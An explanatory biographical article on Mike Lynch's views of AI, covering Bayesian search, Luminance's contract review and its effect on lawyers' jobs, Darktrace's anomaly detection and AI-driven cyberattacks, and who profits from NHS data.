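# Mike Lynch's views on the dangers of AI

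## Who was Mike Lynch, and what did he mean by AI?

Mike Lynch (1965–2024) was a British machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur. He co-founded Autonomy, for some years the largest software company in the United Kingdom. After its sale he set up Invoke Capital, which invested in the security company Darktrace and the legal-AI company Luminance. He also advised the British government on science. He discussed what AI might do to jobs, security and society in interviews, talks and a parliamentary hearing over more than a decade. He was not a scholar of AI risk and never campaigned on it, but he had worked on machine learning since the 1980s, long before most of the people who now argue about it, and made a great deal of money from it.

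### From synthesisers to Autonomy

Lynch grew up in Essex, the son of a firefighter and a nurse, and won a scholarship to a private school, according to his court testimony as reported in *Yacht tragedy* (MacLellan, 2024). In *Mike Lynch OBE* (Sharpe, 2017), an oral-history interview for the Archives of Information Technology, he said that as a schoolboy he wanted a digital sampler, an instrument that records sounds and plays them back as notes. It cost £100,000, which would have taken him a few hundred years to earn from his paper round, so he built his own and sold the design. The sampler led him to signal processing, the mathematics of extracting useful information from sound, images and other measurements, and he finished a doctoral thesis on it at Cambridge in 1990.

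Lynch's thesis, *Adaptive techniques in signal processing and connectionist models*, was about programs that correct themselves. A filter, in this sense, multiplies each recent piece of a signal by a number, called its weight, and adds up the results. An adaptive filter also compares its output with the output it should have given, then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Lynch developed a way of adjusting the weights that was designed to settle faster than the standard one, and combined several such methods into a general system for tasks such as recognising patterns. "Connectionist model" was the term at the time for a neural network, which is made of simple units whose connections have the same kind of adjustable weights. When Sharpe asked what the doctorate had been in, Lynch gave the title and added that it "would now be called machine learning". Machine learning software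 finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by people.

His first success with it was in police work. After a murder, he told Sharpe, thirty or forty fingerprint experts might spend three weeks searching the files by hand. The machine that his company Cambridge Neurodynamics built in the early 1990s took about five minutes. The police then brought him a harder problem. A large case produces more witness statements than one officer can read, so nobody notices that something similar happened in another case ten years before. Lynch's team wrote a program to find such links in text, saw that it had uses well beyond police work, and in 1996 turned it into a separate company, Autonomy. Its customers were organisations with masses of emails, documents and recorded calls that an ordinary database could not handle.

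Hewlett-Packard bought Autonomy in 2011 for about $11 billion, and a year later wrote off $8.8 billion of its value. In 2022 the High Court in London found that Hewlett-Packard had "substantially succeeded" in its claim that Lynch and his finance chief, Sushovan Hussain, had fraudulently inflated Autonomy's performance, according to Brick Court Chambers (2025), a set of London barristers. A San Francisco jury acquitted Lynch of all the American criminal charges in June 2024, and he died that August, aged 59, when his yacht sank off Sicily. The High Court ruled in July 2025 that his estate and Hussain owed £740 million, which The Irish Times (2025) expected to bankrupt the estate. In March 2026 the court ordered the estate to pay a further $236 million in interest, the Law Gazette reported.

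Most of what Lynch said about AI dates from the years between the sale and the American trial. He founded Invoke Capital in 2012 and raised $1 billion for it. The firm invested in young companies and ran sales, customer support and other operations for them while their engineers worked on the product. Its holdings came to include Darktrace, Luminance, the fraud-detection company Featurespace and the medical-data company Sophia Genetics. According to his profile at the Royal Society, which elected him a fellow in 2014, Lynch also sat on the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British government on science policy. He gave up the council seat after American prosecutors charged him in 2018.

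### Evidence changes the odds

The yacht's name was *Bayesian*, after the branch of statistics on which Lynch had built Autonomy. Thomas Bayes was an eighteenth-century English clergyman, and the theorem that carries his name is a rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. In terms of odds it runs as follows:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

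The classic illustration is the sunrise, though Lynch's own examples were about words. The sunrise example comes from Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay in 1763, after Bayes's death, and added an appendix of worked cases. Price imagined a person newly arrived in the world who watches the sun set and does not know whether it will return. The sun has some fixed chance of returning after any given night, but the newcomer does not know that chance, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible. The odds that the chance is above one half are therefore 1 to 1.

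Then the sun comes up. If the unknown chance of a sunrise is above one half, its average value is three quarters; if it is below one half, the average is one quarter. A sunrise is therefore three times as probable in the first case as in the second, so the odds that the chance is above one half move from even to 3 to 1. They rise to 7 to 1 after a second sunrise and 15 to 1 after a third. After *n* sunrises they are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 to 1, which for ten is 2,047 to 1. These are the odds that the sun usually returns. On the same assumptions, the probability that it returns tomorrow grows more slowly, to two thirds after one sunrise, three quarters after two, and four fifths after three.

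Price gave two warnings that apply to software that learns from examples. The first is that no finite number of past sunrises makes the next one certain, because something that has never interfered before may do so tomorrow. The second is that his calculation assumes a person who knows nothing else about nature. Someone with experience of the world starts from different odds and can learn much more from a single case.

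Lynch applied the same reasoning to language. In *Q & A*, an interview for *Technology Review*, Pontin (2009) asked him why statistics should help a computer search through text. Lynch answered that if you cut all the words out of the world's books and newspapers and drew them from a bag, you would get gibberish. On a real page, the word "walk" becomes more probable once "dog" has appeared, because the writer had the idea of a dog in mind. A program that has counted the words on enough pages can work backwards from the words to the idea. Lynch also gave the example of Nicole Kidman, whom such a program would recognize as a star in the sense of a film actor, not a ball of gas.

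Some invented figures show how that works. Suppose a page contains the word "star", and actors and astronomy are equally likely subjects. The word "film" appears on 20 in 100 pages about actors and 1 in 100 about astronomy, so finding it on the page moves the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of actors. If the page also contains "gas", which appears on 1 in 100 pages about actors and 30 in 100 about astronomy, the odds become 3 to 2 in favour of astronomy, assuming the two words occur independently of each other within each subject. The program is given no definition of "star" and relies only on these counts, which change when the pages do.

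Lynch thought this last point was decisive. He gave Pontin the example of someone who wants every article about the company Apple and writes a rule to find those containing "Apple" and "computer" but not "tree" or "fruit". The rule keeps growing, and when the iPhone comes out, somebody has to edit it. Writing down the meanings of words has the same problem. In "The dog walked into the room and it was furry", a reader knows that "it" is the dog because dogs are more often furry than rooms are. Lynch said that giving a computer that knowledge by hand means having "PhDs sitting in back rooms" recording that dogs have fur, and even then the entries are true only in some contexts.

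Lynch was willing to take the statistical approach a long way. In *The Doors of Probability*, Grossman reported on a talk Lynch gave in October 2012 at Nesta, a British innovation charity. Lynch argued that science had traditionally tried to understand a process in order to control its outcome, while computing was moving towards extracting answers directly from huge numbers of outcomes. In medicine, that might mean a black box that recommends a treatment without anyone knowing why it works. He conceded that many people thought this heresy, "but if the treatment makes the patient better..."

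### "Shorthand for machine learning"

In the summer of 2017, Lynch gave evidence to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, an informal group of British parliamentarians formed that January to study the technology's effects on trade, employment and the law. He took a question from Tim Pullan, the founder of another legal-AI company, who asked from the audience whether the speakers could say what AI was. *Luminance Backer Mike Lynch*, a report by the legal technology trade site Artificial Lawyer, describes this as a nervous moment.

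Lynch said AI was two technologies. One was the expert system, prominent in the 1980s, which applies rules that programmers have collected from human specialists, such as which disease to consider when a patient has a certain symptom and test result. The other was the new wave of machine learning and neural networks. He said only the second was having an effect on the world, so in practice "AI is just shorthand for machine learning". He was extending to the whole field an objection he had made to hand-written search rules eight years earlier.

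When Lynch spoke of AI's dangers, he meant software whose behaviour depends on the examples it has learned from, not robots or conscious machines. This is why he kept returning to the question of who holds the data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit his definition because they are also neural networks trained on examples. But Lynch was speaking five years before ChatGPT, and the products he dealt with each did one kind of work, such as reading contracts or monitoring a computer network. He used a separate term, "broad AI", for a system able to do everything a human can.

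Lynch considered himself a pioneer of AI in this sense, and when Sharpe asked him to sum up his career, he said he hoped people would remember Autonomy as "one of the world's first true AI companies". He was much more sceptical of the companies that asked him for money. He told the parliamentary group that most of the proposals he saw involved machine learning, but that 90% of them did not really have AI, another 5% had never tried their product in the real world, and the last 5% were real. These claims seem contradictory if AI is shorthand for machine learning, but presumably he meant that most applicants claimed to use machine learning and few did.

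The percentages are one investor's impression. Lynch gave no number of proposals and no test for telling real AI from the rest, and the estimate made the few companies he had backed look good. His explanation is more useful than the figures. He said most companies "will demo very well, but not work in the real world", and most investors could not tell the difference, so he expected some investors to become disillusioned. Bayes's theorem shows why a demonstration is such poor evidence. If 5% of companies have real AI, as he estimated, and all of them give good demonstrations but so do 90% of the others, a good demonstration only raises the odds that a company's AI is real from 1 to 19 to about 1 to 17. Only a trial under conditions that the developers did not choose would change the odds much.

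### What he said, and to whom

Lynch mostly spoke to audiences interested in technology or business, and he seldom made danger his main subject. *Lynch* (Mann, 2014) covers a public lecture for Britain's television and engineering societies, and Legal IT Insider's *On the Sofa with Mike Lynch, founder of Invoke Capital* is an interview for people who buy software for law firms. One article, IBTimes UK's *Creating Darktrace*, is in his own voice. It opens with AI-based cyberattacks, then tells how he started the company. City AM's *Mike Lynch feared he would die in prison if convicted* summarises an interview he gave the *Times* after his acquittal, about the trial and his fear of dying in prison.

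| Date | Occasion | Main subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Magazine interview | Bayesian statistics and search | Pontin |
| October 2012 | Talk at Nesta | Bayes, and learning from outcomes | Grossman |
| May 2014 | Public lecture | Intelligent machines and television | Mann |
| 2016 or 2017 | Trade interview | Machine learning in law firms | Legal IT Insider |
| January 2017 | Oral history | His career, with remarks on jobs and catastrophe | Sharpe |
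| Summer 2017 | Parliamentary group | Definition of AI, data, start-ups | Artificial Lawyer |
| 2021 | Article by Lynch | The founding of Darktrace | IBTimes UK |
| July 2024 | Newspaper interview | His trial and acquittal | City AM |

The remaining sources are more interviews and a webinar, mostly from 2015 to 2020. There is no known op-ed by Lynch on AI risk, and no known interview from 2023 or 2024 in which he discussed it.

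These sources differ in how closely they preserve Lynch's words. Sharpe's interview is a full transcript, including hesitations, whereas Lynch's evidence to the parliamentary group comes from a reporter's account that mixes quotation with interpretation. His remarks on risk are also short. Several are answers to a single question, and he had agreed to talk for half an hour.

Lynch had money in much of what he praised. When Sharpe asked about Invoke's success rate in January 2017, he replied that Darktrace's valuation had gone from a few million to more than 500 million in two years, and that Luminance was growing exponentially. He once owned over 20% of Darktrace, according to City AM, and Fortune (2024) reported that he and his wife still held about 7% in April 2024. A security company like Darktrace sells more when its customers fear attacks by AI, and a legal-software company like Luminance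 sells more when law firms believe that a machine can do part of a lawyer's job. Lynch publicly warned of such attacks and said that machines could do such work. He may well have believed both things before he invested, but he stood to profit if others believed them too.

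## Did he expect AI to take professional jobs?

Lynch expected AI to take over much of the work that professionals do, and he usually added that they would be better off without that work. In 2015 Wired reported his account of a third revolution, in which machines had first replaced muscle, then repetitive calculation, and were now starting on "thoughtful tasks". After the first two changes, people could move into other work, as when a labourer's son became a clerk or a clerk's daughter an accountant, but the third affects accountants too. The idea was also useful in marketing, and Darktrace (2016) called machine learning "the third great revolution in automation" in a white paper.

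Lynch is known to have given only one figure for job losses, and he took it from someone else's report. On 31 January 2017, when Sharpe asked him where technology was going, he said he had read a report the day before "that said three out of ten jobs are going to go". He did not name the report or say which country or how many years it covered, and he moved straight on to personalised medicine and the Internet of Things. He evidently found losses on that scale plausible enough to repeat, but it would be a stretch to call the figure his own forecast.

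### How Luminance reads a contract

Law was the profession Lynch knew best. Autonomy had owned iManage, which supplied law firms with document-management software, and a large business that searched electronic records for lawsuits. In September 2016 Invoke announced that it was investing in Luminance, a start-up founded by lawyers, mathematicians and specialists in company takeovers. According to *Luminance launches with backing of Invoke Capital* (2016), published by the London law firm Slaughter and May, the firm had spent several months testing the software, which could process hundreds of pages a minute.

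Luminance was built for due diligence, the check of a company's contracts and records before somebody buys it. The buyer needs to know, for example, whether the company's largest customer may end its contract if the company is sold. Teams of lawyers traditionally read all the documents to find out. According to Artificial Lawyer, Lynch told the parliamentary group in 2017 that due diligence was a good place to use AI "because you had all that data".

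The software combined two kinds of machine learning, which Luminance described in its write-up of a May 2020 webinar with Lynch. Unsupervised learning comes first and needs no labels or instructions from a lawyer. Suppose a buyer uploads 1,000 supply contracts. A simple program of this kind turns each clause into numbers, such as counts of its words, and groups clauses with similar numbers. Termination clauses use much the same words, so they end up together even though nobody has told the program what a termination clause is. If 990 of these clauses require ninety days' notice and ten let the customer leave at once when the supplier changes hands, the program separates those ten from the rest and shows them to a lawyer.

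Lynch thought this was the main advance over older software, which searched for key words or exact clauses. He told Legal IT Insider that in due diligence "you don't always start out knowing what's strange".

Supervised learning then uses the lawyer's response. Suppose the program has found the words "change of control" in 36 clauses, and lawyers have marked 30 of those as giving the customer a right to leave. The odds that the next such clause gives that right are 30 to 6, or 5 to 1. If the lawyers then reject the program's next twelve suggestions, the odds fall to 30 to 18, or 5 to 3, and the program has to find other words that separate the two kinds of clause. In its announcement, Slaughter and May called the underlying method recursive Bayesian estimation. "Recursive" means that the odds after one piece of evidence become the starting odds for the next, as they did with Price's sunrises.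 Robots use the same method to work out where they are, according to the legal news site RollOnFriday. The site also quoted the firm's lawyers as saying that they taught Luminance to identify clauses when they "fed Luminance documents while we were performing DD", meaning due diligence on real deals, so the lawyers were supplying the examples from which the program learned to do part of their job.

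Lynch had said that Luminance could read language "and actually understand it". A Bloomberg column, republished as Claims Journal's *Why Hire a Corporate Lawyer When a Robot Will Do?* (2016), replied that he was describing a search engine. That is unfair in one respect, because a search engine needs a query and Luminance could flag an odd clause that nobody had asked about. But the columnist was right to be suspicious of "understand", because a program can group clauses by their words without identifying what they would cost the buyer. If all 1,000 contracts contain the same ruinous clause, the clause looks normal and unsupervised learning alone gives the program no basis for flagging it, so someone still has to know that it is ruinous.

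### "Replacing lawyers"

Lynch described the effect on lawyers differently to different people. At the launch he told Reuters, in a story SBS News ran as *Lawyers replaced by robots?*, that lawyers could give up "the grunt work" of ploughing through 50,000 documents and do better analysis of what the machine found. Business Insider's *Autonomy founder Mike Lynch says his $1 billion startup fund has backed* quotes him telling a London technology conference that Luminance would replace "some of the menial tasks of law firms". He was blunter when Sharpe asked about the success rate of his investments, saying that Luminance "is replacing lawyers with artificial intelligence for due diligence" and was growing exponentially.

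These statements are compatible, since software can replace lawyers at one task and leave them with others, but he chose to stress different things in each. Luminance's customers were law firms, and the lawyers who decided whether to buy it would not have wanted to hear that it replaced lawyers. The same fact was a selling point in a conversation about how well Invoke was doing.

Lynch gave his fullest answer in a 2016 interview with Legal IT Insider, within about two months of Luminance's launch. The online version gives no year for the November newsletter in which it first appeared, but Legal IT Insider (2016) lists the interview in the contents of its October/November 2016 issue.

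He said lawyers were still very important, "but for the creative input not the slogging", and that paying them highly to read millions of unremarkable documents was a very bad idea. He thought some people would always "prophesise doom". It had been obvious, he said, that purchase ledgers, where clerks recorded what a company had bought and owed, would be replaced, but people "could never envisage that new jobs would be created".

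In the same interview, though, he narrowed the work he had just left to lawyers, saying machine learning would "move on to negotiating contracts". Banks were already taking lawyers out of the lead on standard derivatives, where software could pick the clauses and optimise the negotiation, and mathematics could draft a standard contract. Luminance's chief executive, Emily Foges, had said in the launch announcement that lawyers freed from reading would have more time to negotiate the terms of a deal, but Lynch expected machines to take on negotiation too. He never said what "creative input" consisted of, so it is hard to tell how much work he thought would be left for lawyers.

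Lynch had expected lawyers to resist AI, but by July 2017 he was saying that "they are falling like dominos", according to Artificial Lawyer. He suspected that a change in their business model was partly responsible. A firm that bills by the hour loses income when software shortens the work, while a firm paid a fixed price keeps the savings. Lynch had already told Legal IT Insider that changes in pricing were forcing firms to become more efficient. He did not dwell on the fact that fixed prices also give firms a reason to employ fewer people to read contracts.

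### A hundred times as many contracts

In the 2020 webinar, Lynch said lawyers had to learn to let go, "with the machine doing 99% of the tedious work" and the human keeping the valuable 1%. The webinar was a Luminance marketing event, and he offered no measurement to support the figure. Taken literally, though, it means his reassurance about jobs has to hold even when machines do almost all of the tedious work.

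A lawyer who reads 60 documents an hour would need about 1,667 hours, most of a working year, to read 100,000 of them. If the machine did 99% of that work, about 17 hours would remain. To keep the lawyer as busy as before with this kind of work, the number of documents would have to grow a hundredfold, to ten million. Claims Journal's column gives two more modest figures from 2016. Luminance promised to make contract review at least 50% more efficient, and its competitor Kira Systems claimed to cut the time by as much as 90%. If "50% more efficient" means 50% more documents an hour, the three claims compare as follows.

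| Claim | Hours left out of 1,667 | Growth in documents that keeps hours level |
|---|---|---|
| Luminance, 2016: 50% more efficient | 1,111 | 1.5 times |
| Kira Systems, 2016: 90% less time | 167 | 10 times |
| Lynch, 2020: machine does 99% | 17 | 100 times |

Growth of one and a half times is easy to believe. Hundredfold growth is possible where people used to leave nearly all the work undone. If buyers had paid lawyers to read one contract in a hundred, and now had every contract checked for the same money, the lawyers' hours would stay the same. But that can happen only once, because no unread contracts would be left. Cheaper checking might also encourage a few more takeovers, though the cost of due diligence rarely decides whether one company buys another.

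Lynch's 99% figure applied to tedious work, and lawyers differ greatly in how much of it they do. If a junior spends 80 of every 100 hours reading contracts and a partner spends 5, the machine would leave the junior with just under 21 hours of work and the partner with about 95. The partner would hardly notice a change, except that results would come back sooner. The firm could give the junior other work, or hire one junior where it used to hire five.

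Lynch's argument about new jobs does not depend on there being more contracts. The displaced hours might go into work that nobody has thought of yet, as he said happened after the purchase ledgers went. This is a fair reply to anyone who is certain of mass unemployment, since failing to imagine future jobs is poor evidence that there will be none. But it does not show that there will be enough new jobs, or that they will go to the people who lost the old ones. When Lynch told Sharpe about his fingerprint machine, he described how much the policeman loved it but did not mention what became of the experts who used to search the files.

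The computerisation of bookkeeping is a doubtful precedent for the third revolution Lynch described. Those earlier computers could not do most of the work that came afterwards, so employers had to hire people for it. A machine that can do thoughtful tasks may be able to do some of the new jobs as well. Lynch needed a reason to think that people would keep an advantage in those jobs, and the closest he came to giving one was "creative input".

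### Who is losing work in 2026

Lynch told Legal IT Insider that the machine learning of 2016 would soon look like a television from the 1950s, and he was right. The tools economists now study are mostly large language models. These can draft and summarise contracts as well as sort them, so they are a harder test of his optimism about professional jobs than Luminance was.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used American payroll records from the company ADP to follow the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, then compared employment in the groups by age.

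They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

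Employers mostly opened the gap by hiring fewer young people, and much less by parting with the ones they had. This makes Lynch's two descriptions of Luminance easier to reconcile. A firm can keep every lawyer it has, give them all more interesting work, and still replace lawyers by taking on fewer trainees, so the people who lose out are those it never hired.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mainly use AI to help them do the task themselves. Lynch's 99% belongs to the first kind of occupation, and his picture of the lawyer steering the machine belongs to the second.

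None of this proves that AI is the cause. Some of the divergence between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when the researchers allow for education and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs. Stanford's institute for economic policy research, SIEPR, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

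These results cover broad groups of occupations, and the legal profession could differ from them in either direction. As far as they go, the totals favour Lynch's reassurance over the three-in-ten report. But he talked about lawyers as a single group whose work would improve, and lawyers as a whole may well be fine even as the profession becomes harder to enter.

That could eventually hurt the senior lawyers too, or at least their firms. The Bloomberg columnist thought the main difference between a junior and a partner at a leading New York firm was "the sheer quantity of data that the person has seen". In the example above, a junior who once read 100,000 contracts would now read only the 1,000 that the machine could not deal with. Those would be the most instructive ones, and they might teach more than all the ordinary ones. But Luminance had to process the ordinary contracts before it could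 pick out the odd ones, and a trainee may need to do the same.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in their summary of the payroll study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), distinguish knowledge people can write down and teach from knowledge they pick up through practice, mentorship and repeated exposure to real cases. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that depend on the first kind, while employment of experienced workers has grown in those that depend on the second. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now but will have fewer people with the second kind of knowledge in ten years. Lynch, who cared a great deal about training engineers, is not known to have discussed this problem for lawyers.

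He told Sharpe that people starting a career in IT should learn principles, because "there's no point in learning about things that are going to change". His example was the recent effort to have schools teach children coding instead of PowerPoint. Software engineering is now one of the two fields Brynjolfsson and colleagues single out when describing the worry about entry-level jobs.

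## What did he say about cyberattacks and control of data?

Lynch based his view of security on the premise that intruders are already inside every network. In a Wired profile, he gave the example of an attacker who leaves a CD-ROM where a company's staff will find it. Somebody will load it, and its program will then run on a computer inside the company without passing through the firewall, which filters traffic coming in from the internet.

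If a company cannot keep every attacker out of its network, it also has to watch what happens inside, which Lynch explained by analogy with the immune system. Skin keeps out most germs, but some get through, and the body survives because it can tell its own cells from foreign ones. Darktrace based its marketing on the same comparison and called its product the Enterprise Immune System. About three years after the company's founding in 2013, a Darktrace representative told Information Age that the software developed "a sense of self" for each network.

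### How Darktrace looks for intruders

The representative said the usual way to apply machine learning to security was to train a program on all known malicious software and have it look for anything similar. Such a program can miss a new kind of attack, or an employee who steals files with his own password and so uses no malicious software. Darktrace used anomaly detection instead. Its program started with no examples of attacks and learned what was normal for every user and device from the traffic of the network it was installed on. The representative said it learned on each network because even two global banks have completely different networks.

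Suppose a laptop in the accounts department normally exchanges data with six other machines, sends 50 megabytes a day out of the building and has no network activity after seven in the evening. Someone loads the planted disc, and at three in the morning the laptop starts contacting hundreds of machines and sending gigabytes to an unfamiliar server. The program can flag this change without recognising anything on the disc. At the time of the interview, people still decided how to respond to most alarms, though the software could slow an attack while they decided.

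But most unusual behaviour is harmless, because people work late, change jobs and install new software. Suppose an attacker controls one of a company's 10,000 devices, and a program flags 99% of compromised devices and only 0.5% of healthy ones on a given day. These figures are invented and favourable to the program. It would almost certainly flag the compromised device, but it would also flag about 50 healthy ones, so the odds that any flagged device is compromised would be only about 1 to 50. The security team would have to investigate about 50 false alarms every day.

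If the flagged laptop has also contacted a server that nobody else in the company uses, and compromised devices are fifty times as likely to do this as others, the odds that it is compromised rise to about even. So a program of this kind is only useful if it combines several weak signs, which is the kind of calculation Lynch had built Autonomy on.

His premise also creates a problem for his remedy. If the intruder is already in the network when the program starts learning, the program learns the intruder's traffic as part of what is normal, much as Luminance treats a ruinous clause as normal if every contract contains it. The program can still compare similar devices with each other, and an intruder who wants to steal something must eventually do something new. But a patient intruder can steal slowly, and taking an extra 5 megabytes a day from that laptop would probably attract no attention.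 Stealing 100 gigabytes at that rate would take almost 55 years, though the intruder could take a list of passwords on the first day.

Wired also quoted doubts about Darktrace from two prominent security researchers, Ross Anderson and Bruce Schneier, and replies from satisfied customers. Their satisfaction is weak evidence, because customers know which intrusions the software found but not which ones it missed. Schneier (2021), in *The Future of Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, later quoted a research report on the whole field, which found that machine learning could help defenders detect attacks more accurately, but that many of the tools elaborated on old methods and gave attackers new things to attack. It predicted "incremental advances" unless there were further breakthroughs. Such advances would still be worth paying for, but they would fall far short of an immune system.

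In January 2023 the hedge fund Quintessential Capital Management, which stood to gain if Darktrace's share price fell, alleged irregularities in the company's contracts with resellers and customers, a separate issue from whether its method works. Darktrace disputed the allegations, and a review by the accountants EY found a few errors but nothing material. Schwartz (2024), in *Darktrace—the cybersecurity firm with ties to deceased tech tycoon Mike Lynch*, reported that the company attracted renewed scrutiny after Lynch's yacht sank. The private-equity firm Thoma Bravo completed its purchase of Darktrace in October 2024 for about $5.3 billion.

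### Machines against machines

Darktrace also warned that attackers would use AI. The representative told Information Age that about four months earlier, at a client in India, the company had found an attack that used AI to learn how the network and its users behaved, then tried to blend in. The representative said security was becoming "an arms race of machines against machines", and that probably the only defence was for "the good guys" to use AI too. The attack is plausible, since blending in is the obvious way to evade anomaly detection, but the only evidence for it comes from Darktrace, which sold the defence.

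Other warnings came from Darktrace executives. Nicole Eagan, then the company's chief executive, called cybersecurity "an all-out arms race" in an interview with Vieira for a London School of Economics blog. Hackett (2019) reported that she also spoke of an era "when the machines are going to fight back", and that Dave Palmer, the company's director of technology, had told a House of Lords committee that attackers could use AI to imitate people's writing styles. Such imitation makes forged emails from colleagues harder to spot.

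Lynch also gave a warning of this kind in his own name, in his 2021 article for IBTimes UK. In 2017 he had told the parliamentary group on AI that security was one of the fields where "humans alone are incapable of keeping up" with the flow of data. He reasoned the same way about financial markets, which he thought might need AI to regulate them. His claim is about speed and volume, so it holds even if the attackers use no AI. An ordinary program that copies itself to a thousand computers in a few minutes is already too fast for a human team.

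However, Mikko Hypponen, chief research officer of the security company F-Secure, said attackers were unlikely to use AI "any time soon", in Computer Weekly's *Offensive AI unlikely in the near future, says Mikko Hypponen*. He had worked on machine learning for defence for eight years, and thought defenders had the upper hand for the time being. His view deserved some weight because his company could also have profited from fear of such attacks.

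Attackers now use AI. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 1,500 security leaders, reported that AI had sped up the arms race between attackers and defenders, and that companies' own AI systems had given attackers new targets. Darktrace sells security products, so its survey is a poor measure of how many attacks involve AI or how much damage they do. Lynch's general warning has held up, but he and his colleagues talked mostly about using AI for attack and defense, and much less about attacks on AI systems themselves.

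Lynch is not known to have said anything about AI-made propaganda, fake news or deepfakes. The closest comment came from Darktrace's representative, not Lynch, and was about hacking. The representative described the theft of data from the Democratic Party's servers as a "trust attack", meant to make Americans lose faith in democracy.

### Strategic data

Lynch's evidence to the parliamentary group on 10 July 2017 was mostly about who would profit from AI. He used "strategic data" to mean large, deep data sets that AI can learn from, and his example was the patient records of the National Health Service (NHS). Artificial Lawyer explained in its report on the hearing that a medical AI company could not find a comparable store of diagnoses and treatments elsewhere in Britain, and that the records cover the same patients over many years.

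He also described a feedback loop in which Siri, Apple's voice assistant, learns more and improves as more people talk to it, which attracts more users. Early companies therefore get more data and learn more, "in turn cementing their position in the market", according to the evidence published under his name in *Markets and AI-Enabled Business Models* (2017), APPG AI's report on the hearing.

Suppose voice assistant A launches before its rival, B, and has 10,000 recordings to learn from when B has 2,500. If four times as many recordings halve the number of mistakes, A makes half as many mistakes as B, and so four out of five new users choose it. Each new user then supplies 100 more recordings to the assistant they chose.

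| Stage | A's recordings | B's recordings | A's mistakes | B's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's launch | 10,000 | 2,500 | 10% | 20% |
| After 1,000 new users | 90,000 | 22,500 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| After 10,000 more | 890,000 | 222,500 | 1.1% | 2.1% |

A's lead grows from 7,500 recordings to 667,500, and B cannot catch up by working at the same pace, which is Lynch's point. But the difference in quality shrinks from ten percentage points to one. Many users would hardly notice a difference that small, and B could win them over with a lower price, so users would probably stop splitting four to one. The loop is strongest early on, and it stays strong only where small differences matter, as they do more in a program that reads scans for cancer than in a voice assistant.

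In written evidence that APPG AI published, the investor David Kelnar, who spoke at the same hearing, gave another reason for the loop to weaken. Old data keeps its value only if a company can test new versions of its software on it. A fraud-detection company can run a new program on last year's transactions and see whether it catches more fraud. A chatbot company cannot do the same with last year's conversations, because the new version would have said something different and the users would have replied differently. Featurespace, one of Lynch's own investments, was the kind of company that could test new software on old data.

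Data about one task may also be useless for another. Evans (2018), in *Ways to think about machine learning*, called it a misconception that Google "has all the data", because data is not interchangeable. All of Apple's Siri recordings would not help it find a tumour.

Siri turned out to be a poor example. It had an eleven-year head start on ChatGPT and a huge number of users, yet ChatGPT could soon answer a far wider range of questions. OpenAI had trained its models largely on text that people had written for other purposes, so it could start without Siri's users. Lynch was right that data mattered, but he overestimated how much an early lead in users would protect a company whose rivals could learn from another source. No other source can replace decades of patient records, so the NHS is a much better example than Siri.

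### A danger or an opportunity?

Lynch presented the feedback loop mainly as a reason to invest early. APPG AI summarised him as saying that competition was still fairly low, so the first companies to use strategic data would benefit most. An economist might call this a route to monopoly, but neither account of the hearing records him objecting to it in general.

He did object on behalf of the NHS, arguing that the country should avoid a situation in which medical AI companies get access to the records "but then the NHS gets charged excessively for the resulting systems". For example, a program trained on the records might save hospitals £50 million a year and cost £5 million a year to run. A company with sole access to the records could charge nearly £50 million a year for it, but competition from a second company that had also trained a program on them would push the price towards £5 million.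 Lynch's warning is therefore about the terms of access, and the NHS could address it by giving several companies access or by agreeing a price or a share of the profits beforehand.

This was to his credit, since Invoke had invested in Sophia Genetics, a medical-data company. He is not known to have given law firms a similar warning, though they supplied the examples Luminance learned from and then paid to use it.

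Lynch also mildly criticised a partnership between DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a London hospital trust, which were working on an app to help clinicians monitor kidney patients. DeepMind had quietly received the full records of 1.6 million people, many of whom did not have kidney disease. The records included whether they had HIV or had had an abortion. Lynch said the partnership could have been "done a little bit more carefully", as Shead reported in *Tech billionaire Mike Lynch says Google DeepMind's NHS partnership could have been*. DeepMind insisted that it had followed the proper procedures.

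In 2026 the argument is about much larger collections of records. The government has announced a Health Data Research Service and plans to give scientists records with patients' identities removed. The campaign group medConfidential quotes the government's health plan as promising that "data ownership will remain with the NHS or patient" and that ministers will look for ways to make money from access to anonymous data. The second promise comes closer to meeting Lynch's concern. The NHS can own every record and still pay too much for a program trained on them, because owning the records does not by itself mean owning the program. *AI, private platforms, and the risk to NHS data sovereignty* (Strain, 2026), written for the British Medical Association, similarly argues that whoever controls the data AI learns from will control the knowledge that comes out of NHS care.

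Most of the public argument has been about Palantir, an American software company, and the Federated Data Platform, which brings together different kinds of NHS data. Witnesses to the UK Parliament gave procedures and prescriptions as examples. According to Understanding Patient Data's *Health data in the headlines* (2026), the coverage tends to mix four questions: whether the software is any good, whether the governance is strong enough, whether the company shares the NHS's values, and whether the NHS should depend on American technology. These do not include Lynch's question of what the NHS will have to pay for what others learn from its records.

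### Bias, explanations and driverless cars

Lynch briefly named three other problems at the hearing. One was how to insure driverless cars. He listed insurance among the things AI needed to spread, so he seems to have seen it more as an obstacle to the business than a danger to the public. Kelnar, who said individuals bought about 87% of car insurance, expected manufacturers or transport companies to take over much of it. That would make sense if software does the driving, since a passenger can do little to prevent a crash and one fault may affect every car of the same model.

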